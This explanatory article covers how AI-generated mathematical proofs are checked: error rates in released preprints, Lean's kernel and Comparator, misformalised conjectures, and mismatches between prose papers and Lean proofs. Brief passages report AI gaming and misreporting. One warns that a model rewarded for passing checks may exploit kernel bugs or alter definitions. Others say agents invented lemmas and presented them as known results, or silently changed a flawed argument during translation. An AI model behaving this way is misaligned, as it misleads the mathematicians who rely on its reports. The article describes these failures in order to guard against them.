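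An OpenAI spokesperson said the company welcomes scrutiny, corrects errors where it can and withdraws papers it can't repair. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of mathematicians who want to protect the subject from AI, criticised the mass release itself in a statement on 7 October. It said mathematicians hadn't asked for this work and urged them to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Its call for a boycott goes well beyond the question of errors, but the complaint about unrequested work has some merit. If an expert needed two days for each manuscript, checking the unverified half alone would take about three working years.

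Important results can take far more than two days to check. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Many mathematicians consider the argument worthy of a top journal. Nine mathematicians verified and explained it, and it would be hard to find that many experts for each of 372 families.

Some researchers are already using the manuscripts before they have been verified. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) searched 38 of the families for new lemmas, constructions and inequalities, and left their validity for later study. This is a sensible way to look for ideas, because a good lemma can be correct even if the rest of its paper is wrong. Anyone who builds on such a lemma still has to check its proof.

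### Eleven preprints, eleven mistakes

OSVerify, the propose-and-validate method, used GPT-6 Astra to review eleven of OpenAI's preprints more closely. Liu cites the October release for these preprints, each of which reports progress on a central problem. One concerns Kakeya sets (sets that contain a unit line segment in every direction) in four-dimensional space. Others concern unit distances in the plane and the trilinear Hilbert transform, an object in harmonic analysis.

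OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of the eleven. OpenAI's internal review had missed these mistakes, and experts confirmed they were real. The main conclusions still survived revision.

None of the eleven proofs was correct as written, but the main result of each held after repairs, so whether this is a good record depends on whether repairs are allowed. Under most benchmarks, a proof with a serious but repairable gap is invalid, and accepting it is a false acceptance. News reports usually count a problem as solved if the main result holds after repairs.

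Eleven papers are too few for a firm conclusion under either standard. By the same calculation as for QED's 17 acceptances, the main results could fail in up to about 24% of such papers, and at least 76% would contain a mistake. Both limits assume the eleven are typical. Papers on famous problems are probably longer than the rest and so have more room for mistakes, but OpenAI may have checked them more carefully. Liu, who helped develop OSVerify, doesn't say how many false alarms the experts had to read.

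### A broken proof or a false theorem

A proof of an open problem can turn out in several ways:

- The proof is correct as written.
- The proof has a mistake, but someone repairs it. This happened with the eleven preprints and with the proof of the Manin constant conjecture.
- The proof fails and nobody can repair it, so the problem is open again.
- The theorem is false, which takes a counterexample or a proof of the opposite to establish.

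As far as anyone has shown, OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts belong to the third group. The sign error left their results unsupported, but the results may still be true. Wrong answers to the First Proof problems don't cast doubt on the results either, because the organisers already had proofs. The clearest example of a false conclusion is in the contest proof that Moshkov and colleagues' Nemotron models gave full marks 24 times. An explicit counterexample refuted the statement it claimed to prove.

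A theorem is therefore always at least as likely to be true as its proof is to be valid. If *c* is the confidence that the proof is valid, and *t* is the chance that the theorem is true even if the proof isn't, then

chance that the theorem is true = *c* + (1 − *c*)*t*

In the earlier example, a proof that passed every check had a 72% chance of being valid. The theorem then has an 86% chance of being true if *t* is 50%, and a 97% chance if experts already believed the conjecture strongly and *t* is 90%. But with *t* at 90%, the same formula gives 90.5% before any checks, when *c* is only 5%, so most of the 97% comes from what experts already believed and little from the proof.

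A theorem's later confirmation does not by itself show that the checker works, because a checker that approved every proof of a true conjecture, valid or not, would pass the same test. Mathematicians also want proofs for methods they can reuse on other problems, and a method that rests on an invalid step may fail there even if the original theorem was true.

### What an acceptance was worth

The next table compares the cases where both the number of accepted answers or proofs and the experts' verdict are known. For UQ, it counts questions instead of proofs.

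| | Accepted | Upheld | Checking before the experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| UQ, unsolved questions | 91 | 10 (11%) | Automatic checker chosen on exam questions |
| First Proof, organisers' trials | 10 | 2 (20%) | None beyond the model's own confidence |
| First Proof, OpenAI | 6 | About 5 (83%) | ChatGPT, expert feedback and human selection |
| QED | 17 | 17 (100%) | Six kinds of check, all by language models |
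| OpenAI's eleven preprints | 11 | 0 as written, 11 after repair | OpenAI's internal review |

More thorough checking probably helped, but other differences may also explain the results. QED's checkers rejected 197 candidates before the experts saw anything, whereas the organisers' models offered a proof of every lemma. The generators also differed, since UQ used models from 2025 and QED mostly used GPT-5.5, which is much stronger. The problems varied in difficulty, and people contributed to OpenAI's First Proof results.

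The experts applied different standards too. An expert who reads a finished paper may focus on whether the main argument works and overlook a mistake in a minor lemma. OSVerify's review of the preprints looked for any real mistake, so it was bound to find more. A similar review of QED's 17 proofs might also find that some need repairs.

### The errors that got through

The errors in these cases are of several kinds, and each calls for a different check.

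| Kind of error | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sign or reversed condition | OpenAI's three withdrawn manuscripts | Redoing the calculation, or trying an example |
| False or unjustified step | Aletheia's invalid answer to problem 7; the draft on the Manin constant | Suspecting the step and testing it separately |
| Misstated or misapplied source | The wrong definition of "nilpotent" in a Danus reference | Comparing the source with the step that uses it |
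| Changed problem | The first AI argument for the Manin constant conjecture, which proved a weaker statement | Comparing the theorem with the question word by word |
| Result already known | Eight of the 13 Erdős problems | Searching the literature |

A wrong sign is the simplest of these mistakes and can be among the most damaging. If two terms that should cancel, as in *a* − *a* = 0, add up to 2*a* instead, an argument that needs zero fails. The error is easy to miss because the faulty line looks almost the same as the correct one, and a reader who expects the terms to cancel may see them cancel. Reversed conditions are easy to miss for a similar reason. A proof may need every A to be a B but establish only that every B is an A, and both statements contain the same words. Redoing the step without looking at the author's version is a better safeguard than rereading it.

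Catching a false step can take specialist knowledge, which GPT-5.4 lacked when it checked Aletheia's answer to problem 7. Repeated reviews may not catch one either, as when twelve reviews of the draft on the Manin constant found no errors.

When an error comes from a source, the checker may follow the proof perfectly and still be wrong, as Danus's checker was about "nilpotent". If the source itself is wrong, looking it up isn't enough, and the checker has to compare several sources or work out from the definition whether the cited theorem could hold.

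A proof may solve the wrong problem because the problem was misstated. Sawhney and Sellke corrected a misprint in the statement of Erdős problem 1041 in Bloom's database. Had a model proved the misprinted version, a checker that compared the proof with the database would have found a match. No amount of computation spent on the proof could have revealed the misprint. Someone had to go back to what Erdős wrote or notice that the printed question was an odd one to ask.

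When an AI proves a result that was already known, the proof may be correct, but the claim to have solved an open problem is wrong. That claim also makes the system look better at open problems than it is, because the model may have seen the earlier solution in training. However, the earlier proof makes correctness easier to check, because it gives the checker an independent argument to compare with the new one, which an open problem lacks.

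These examples don't show how common each kind of error is. A sign error that forces a company to withdraw three papers gets into the news, but the authors may be the only people who ever learn of a small gap in a minor lemma. The table also doesn't include errors that experts missed.

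## What does a formal proof checker settle, and what does it leave open?

A formal proof checker would catch a sign error in the middle of an argument, like the one that made OpenAI withdraw three manuscripts, because the steps after it would no longer follow. Experts therefore don't have to read a formally checked argument, but they still have to read the statement of the theorem, because the check doesn't establish that it is the one the mathematicians asked about.

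### How Lean checks a step

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. An author usually builds a proof from tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "split this into cases". Tactics produce an explicit proof with every inference spelled out. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Lean then passes this proof to a small trusted program called the kernel. Tactics can be complicated and may contain bugs, but they don't decide whether a proof is correct.

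The kernel applies a short list of fixed rules. When a proof uses an earlier theorem, for example, the kernel checks that the proof proves each of that theorem's conditions in exactly the required form. In the faulty proof that there are infinitely many primes, the author would have to prove formally that the product of the first *n* primes, plus 1, is always prime. No such proof exists, since 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 + 1 = 30031 = 59 × 509. The author could fill the gap with Lean's placeholder, "sorry", but Lean records this, and the theorem doesn't count as proved.

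A language model that checks this proof may accept the same false claim as the model that wrote it. The kernel doesn't rely on learned ideas about primes, so it can't share that mistake. It can have bugs, but a generator's mathematical mistakes are unlikely to trigger them by accident.

They could line up if a model searched for loopholes, since a model rewarded for passing the check may learn to exploit a bug or change a definition. Lean's reference manual therefore groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with malicious ones. For these it recommends a stricter tool, Comparator, which works as follows:

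1. Someone trustworthy writes a file that states the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof.
2. Comparator confirms that the submitted file proves exactly this theorem, using the same definitions throughout.
3. Several independently written kernels check the proof.
4. Comparator rejects the proof if it assumes any axiom that the user has not permitted.

When several kernels check the same proof, a bug in one matters only if all the others have it too. Users still have to trust Lean's logic, Comparator itself, the isolated environment in which it runs, and the statement in the first file. According to the manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

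### When 5 − 10 equals 0

In Lean, the natural numbers are the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and subtraction on them never gives a result below 0. Lean's *Natural numbers* gives the example 5 − 10 = 0, although the same subtraction gives −5 if the author declares the numbers to be integers. Division of natural numbers discards the remainder, so 21/5 = 4, and according to the definition on LeanSearch, dividing by 0 returns 0. For real numbers, too, 1/0 = 0.

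A function in Lean must return something for every input, and 0 is a convenient result for division by 0. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2023), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the rule (*a* + *b*)/*c* = *a*/*c* + *b*/*c* as the standard example. For real numbers, Lean users can apply this rule without first ruling out *c* = 0, because both sides are then 0. The convention causes no contradictions, because rules that fail at 0, such as *c* × (1/*c*) = 1, carry the condition that *c* is not 0.

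But such conventions can change what a statement means. Paul Erdős and Ernst Straus conjectured that for every whole number *n* from 2 upwards there are positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* with

4/*n* = 1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z*

The Erdős–Straus conjecture says that for every integer *n* ≥ 2, there are positive integers *x*, *y* and *z* such that 4/*n* = 1/*x* + 1/*y* + 1/*z*. For example, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. Suppose someone types the conjecture into Lean and declares all four variables to be natural numbers. Division then discards remainders, so 4/*n* is 0 whenever *n* is 5 or more. Since 1/2 is also 0, choosing *x* = *y* = *z* = 2 gives 0 = 0 + 0 + 0. The cases *n* = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. Lean's kernel is right to accept this proof, because it proves the statement as typed, but the conjecture itself, which has been open for decades, remains unproved.

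Other slips are harmless. If the author uses proper fractions but forgets to say that *x*, *y* and *z* are not 0, Lean allows 1/0 = 0 as one of the terms, so two fractions would be enough. But any fraction 1/*m* can be split into 1/(*m* + 1) + 1/(*m*(*m* + 1)), so two fractions can always become three, and the conjecture is as hard as before. Someone has to think about the mathematics to tell whether a slip is harmless.

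### A model and Lean in a loop

If the formal statement correctly expresses the problem, a model can search for a proof until its compute budget runs out, with no risk of accepting a wrong one. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues tried this on several hundred open problems in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (May 2026).

The basic agent starts from a Lean file that contains the theorem and a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro edits the file, Lean checks it, and the model uses any error message in its next attempt. If a session ends with gaps in the proof, the model adds a note on what it has learned, and the next session continues from there.

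A more elaborate agent runs ten of these loops at once, with a shared collection of partial proofs. A cheaper language model ranks the partial proofs by how plausible, clear and new they are, and the search tends to build on those ranked highest. The loops can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, a system that DeepMind trained to prove theorems in Lean. The ranking may well be wrong, but a mistake there wastes computation and cannot put a false step into the finished proof.

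The elaborate agent solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars, but that figure excludes the 344 the agent failed to solve, each of which could take up to 3,000 sessions. Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that finding the tractable problems was a significant expense.

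The researchers then ran the basic agent on the nine solved problems, and it solved them all. The elaborate agent cost between a half and a fifth as much as the basic one on two of the harder problems, but about twice as much on most of the others. This comparison favours the elaborate agent because it leaves out any problem that only the basic agent could have solved. Neither smaller models in the same loop nor AlphaProof alone solved any of the nine.

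In failed attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even when it was told not to. In others, it relied on lemmas that it had invented but described as known results. An and colleagues also saw models invent theorems in proofs written in ordinary prose, and their system needs a separate phase to catch this. In Lean, the invented lemma still has "sorry" in place of a proof, so the proof fails without anyone having to search the literature.

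### From 44 conjectures to 147

Progress since May has been fast. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), an August study from Epoch AI, gave general-purpose models the same 492 conjectures and a few simple tools. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them with a limit of $50 per attempt, and its successful attempts cost about $10 on average. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random subset of 100 with a $200 limit. Each tenfold increase in spending added roughly ten percentage points to the share resolved. Neither access to 476,000 mathematics papers nor a more complex agent made a difference.

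*Eureka* (November 2026) describes a free service built on an open DeepSeek model with no special training. The service proved 670 of 672 Putnam competition problems in Lean, and checking took only 9% of the running time. This result shows that models can now write formal proofs fluently, but it doesn't show that they can solve open problems, because Putnam problems have known solutions.

Conjectures about integer sequences are comparatively safe to formalise. Adamczewski points out that they mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, whereas a statement in geometry may rest on a long chain of definitions, any of which could be wrong. The encyclopedia lists the first terms of every sequence, so Tsoukalas and colleagues made their agent prove "test lemmas" showing that the formal definition produces these terms. If a subtraction that stops at 0 had changed the sequence, the terms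 would probably not match. But the lemmas check only the definition of the sequence, so they would miss a condition left out of the conjecture itself.

The jump from 44 to 147 is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because Tsoukalas and colleagues counted only conjectures that people had reviewed and found to be correctly formalised and new. Adamczewski did not review the statements, and thinks that at least some are probably wrong and that wrong ones are easier to resolve. When Adamczewski rechecked Claude Opus 4.8's answers with Comparator, the total fell from 147 to 144, mainly because of defects in the statements of five conjectures.

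### Wrong statements are easier to prove

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of 7,559 statements in Lean, led by researchers at Google DeepMind. Of these, 1,642 are open conjectures. The maintainers have corrected 291 statements that did not mean what their authors intended.

| What went wrong | Corrected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The formal version misrepresented the source | 140 | It fixed a graph's vertices in advance, although the question lets them vary |
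| The author misjudged Lean's numbers or operations | 103 | It required every coefficient of a polynomial to be odd, including the endless zeros above the highest power |
| The source relied on an unstated convention | 23 | The question was only about sufficiently large numbers |
| The source had changed as people repeated it | 15 | The words "at most" had dropped out of a condition |
| The author misread Lean's syntax | 9 | A bracket was in the wrong place |
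| The source itself had a mathematical error | 1 | The original wording of Erdős problem 728 |

An audit of 100 statements in the collection, most of them solved problems or simple tests, found 14 that were unfaithful. Seven had a slightly different meaning but were no easier, and four were impossible to prove. The other three were weaker than intended, and at most two of those allowed a trivial proof.

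Even a 2% error rate matters, because a search for proofs will pick out the faulty statements. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 open conjectures have a trivial proof because they were misstated. An agent that solves all 20 and 2.5% of the rest, the success rate on the Erdős problems, will report about 45 solutions, and nearly half will be worthless. Similarly, the maintainers regularly run AlphaProof and other provers on the collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find faulty statements.

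An unexpectedly easy proof is a useful warning that the formal statement may not match the intended problem. People have to reread the statement every time a proof passes the checker, as experts did for each of the nine Erdős problems. This takes much less work than refereeing the proof, because the statement is usually far shorter.

### One misunderstanding, written twice

A model that writes both the paper and the Lean file can misread the problem once and carry the misreading into both. For example, Erdős often asked about the density of a set of whole numbers. The natural density is the value that the share of numbers up to *N* belonging to the set approaches as *N* grows. If the share never settles, the set has no natural density, but it still has a lower density, which is the lowest value the share keeps returning close to. If the question concerns lower density and the model takes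 it to mean natural density, the paper will prove a theorem about the wrong density and Lean will confirm it. Comparing the paper with the Lean file won't reveal the error, because both contain the same misreading.

Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent solved versions of three problems that differed from the intended ones. It first solved Erdős problems 125 and 741 with "density" read as natural density. People then clarified that problem 125 meant lower density and one part of problem 741 meant upper density, and the agent solved the corrected versions too. It also answered a question from a list by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. A numerical search then suggested a counterexample to the complex version, and the agent proved that it works.

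In Green's case, the author could say what he meant. Other evidence from outside the model includes known values, such as the listed terms of a sequence, and simple consequences that the statement should have. The *Formal Conjectures* collection contains 2,144 test statements for checking such consequences. A formal statement that other people wrote before the model began work is better evidence, because the model's misreading cannot have influenced it, though it may contain other mistakes. This independence is weakening, because most recent additions to the collection came from authors using AI tools, and reviewers also use language models to compare the additions with their sources. A person who knows both Lean and the subject must still approve every addition.

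The number of definitions in a formal statement also matters. In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture. The conjecture says roughly that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra of operators built from them. One of its conditions is that every element of the group except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. Without this condition, the two groups with four elements would be a counterexample, because they satisfy the other main condition, property (T), and produce the same algebra (four copies of the complex numbers) even though they are different groups. To rely on a formal disproof, a specialist must therefore confirm that the Lean statement includes the condition about conjugates and defines the algebra correctly.

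Lean also cannot show who had an idea first. According to Liu, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas behind OpenAI's results came from their own unpublished work.

### A correct theorem and an unchecked paper

In September 2026, OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can produce infinite speeds in finite time under a smooth outside force. It published a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a Lean proof of about 230,000 lines. The theorem is correct, but two disputes about its meaning followed.

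Liu writes that this is not the Millennium Prize problem, because the version without a force is harder and more interesting. The *Formal Conjectures* maintainers point out that the official problem lists four alternatives and that OpenAI's theorem establishes two of them. These positions are compatible, because the official wording allows a force in those two alternatives, though many mathematicians care more about the case without one. The distinction may soon matter less, because in November Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that infinite speeds also occur without a force, with a Lean library of about 600,000 lines. When Liu wrote about it that month, they had not yet released the numerical part, so nobody else could check the whole proof.

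OpenAI took its formal statement of the problem from the *Formal Conjectures* collection and changed only technical details such as notation. People outside OpenAI had written that statement, so using it is good protection against a misreading shared by the paper and the Lean file.

The other dispute is about the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that a Lean proof may give no support to the prose proof it accompanies. They begin with a small example, the claim that

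*x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 ≥ 0 whenever *x* ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra was given a wrong proof of an inequality, which factorises the left side as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² and says that both factors are at least 0. The correct factorisation is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to put the argument into Lean, the model used the correct factorisation without noting the change, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem now has a formal proof, but the original argument is still wrong.

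When a model translates a proof into Lean, it uses the prose as a guide and revises its Lean version until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the final version proves the theorem, but not whether it follows the prose. If the prose contains an error, the model can succeed only by departing from the prose.

Bastounis and colleagues then show that OpenAI's Lean proof departs from its paper in at least two places. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs *m* + 5. In another part, the Lean proof reaches a different bound on the effect of pressure by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues take no position on whether the paper is correct, and they accept that Lean has established the theorem. (Liu describes them as disputing whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but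 their examples concern the proof.)

These differences are not errors in the paper. The Lean proof proves the theorem with its weaker bound, so the theorem does not need the stronger one. The differences matter to someone who wants to use the lemma elsewhere. A mathematician who needs the bound with *m* + 4 derivatives has only the paper's argument for it, and must check that argument like any other prose proof. Similarly, a Lean proof attached to any of the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October establishes the manuscript's main theorem, but not necessarily the lemmas used to prove it.

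Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. Their claim covers all possible texts, so it rules out a perfect automatic translator, but a person or a model can still compare one particular paper with one Lean file. Bastounis and colleagues did this themselves and found the work delicate and very time-consuming.

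### Comparing the text with Lean

Several groups are trying to automate checking whether the formal theorem means the same as the written theorem, and whether each step of the formal proof matches the corresponding step of the written proof.

*Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) has a model match phrases of the source text to passages of Lean. The model records any phrase that has no counterpart, which reveals missing conditions. It also has to read the Lean definitions the statement uses, because a passage can look right but use a wrong definition. It judges faithfulness separately from truth, since a faithful translation of a false statement should also be false.

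*FaithSieve* (2026) applies a similar check to the steps of a proof. A model scores each Lean statement on several points, including whether it concerns the same objects as the original step, whether implications run in the same direction, and whether assumptions and conclusions keep their roles. The statement passes only if the total and every critical score are above a threshold, so a high score on one point can't make up for a reversed implication.

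These tools bring back the problem that Lean removed, because they rely on the judgement of a language model, which may share the translator's misunderstanding. But the model only has to compare two short passages, which is a narrower task than deciding whether a proof works. Checking only that Lean can read the statement is much weaker, since the trivial version of the Erdős–Straus conjecture would pass. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) therefore tests separately whether Lean can read a translation and whether the translation keeps the original meaning, using 227 statements from university textbooks. Even there, 18 statements were false as printed or had lost context when the researchers extracted them.

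### Between prose and Lean

Formalising a research paper can take experts months or years, even with AI assistance, and Lean's library still lacks many of the definitions that modern research uses. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* proposes keeping the structure of a formal proof without the formal language. A model divides the proof into blocks, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary English. Each block lists the earlier blocks it uses, and no block may depend on itself, even indirectly, which rules out circular arguments.

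The same model then checks each block separately, using only that block's premises and argument and the premises and conclusions of the blocks it relies on. Another step determines whether the reported errors are serious enough to reject the proof. The whole procedure runs several times, and the proof is rejected if any run rejects it.

In an attempted proof of a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, one lemma established that a set *S* cannot contain both a number *d* and its negative −*d*. A later step wrongly used the lemma to conclude that all the nonzero numbers in *S* have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. In a long proof, a reader may remember the lemma only vaguely and accept the stronger version. The block format puts the lemma's exact wording next to the step that uses it, and the checker found the mismatch.

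The researchers tested the method with GPT-5.4 mini on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected. It found considerably more of these errors than a direct reading did and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. On contest proofs, both methods found around 90% of the faulty steps. The method therefore helps most on long research papers, where a checker has the most to keep track of.

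Rewriting a proof into blocks has the same weakness as translating it into Lean. The model may fix a flaw without mentioning it, and the checker will then approve a better proof than the original. To reduce this risk, the method can compare the blocks with the original several times and correct any differences. But a language model makes that comparison and every later judgement, which limits how confident we can be in the result. The kernel removes this limit for the steps of a formal proof.

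### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that every point where the zeta function equals 0 has real part 1/2, apart from the zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge released the proof as a Lean formalisation of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note but no conventional paper.

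Reading the proof at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day with no days off, would take about eight years. Lean's kernel checks every line, so nobody has to read it all. A careful reader would still check the statement, which takes only a few lines, and the definitions behind it, including the zeta function, which Lean's library already defines. For example, the zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean must assign it a value there, so the statement should exclude that point.

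No language-model checker could give comparable assurance for a proof this long. If one in every million lines it accepted were wrong, the proof would contain 17 wrong lines on average. The kernel applies the same rules to every line, so a long proof is less secure than a short one only if it is more likely to run into a bug in the kernel.

Mathematicians can therefore be sure that the Riemann hypothesis is true without knowing why. Liu recalls a similar example from 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer work through a huge number of cases. Their proof began a long debate about whether an argument too long for any person to survey counts as a proof. But people had devised the strategy for that proof and could explain it, and the computer only worked through the cases.

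Formal proofs can be understandable. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with Claude, to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a map given by polynomials can be reversed. The counterexample is an explicit map in three variables. Others confirmed it within a day in Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean, and the mathematician Terence Tao published an explanation. The map is short enough to write down, so people could study how it works almost as soon as it was confirmed.

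Number theorists have yet to extract the ideas in the Riemann hypothesis proof from its code. They have a practical reason to do so, because Liu reports that the method extends to the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a large family of related functions. A model could help by writing a longer explanation of the proof in prose, but Lean's check of the 17 million lines would not cover that explanation.
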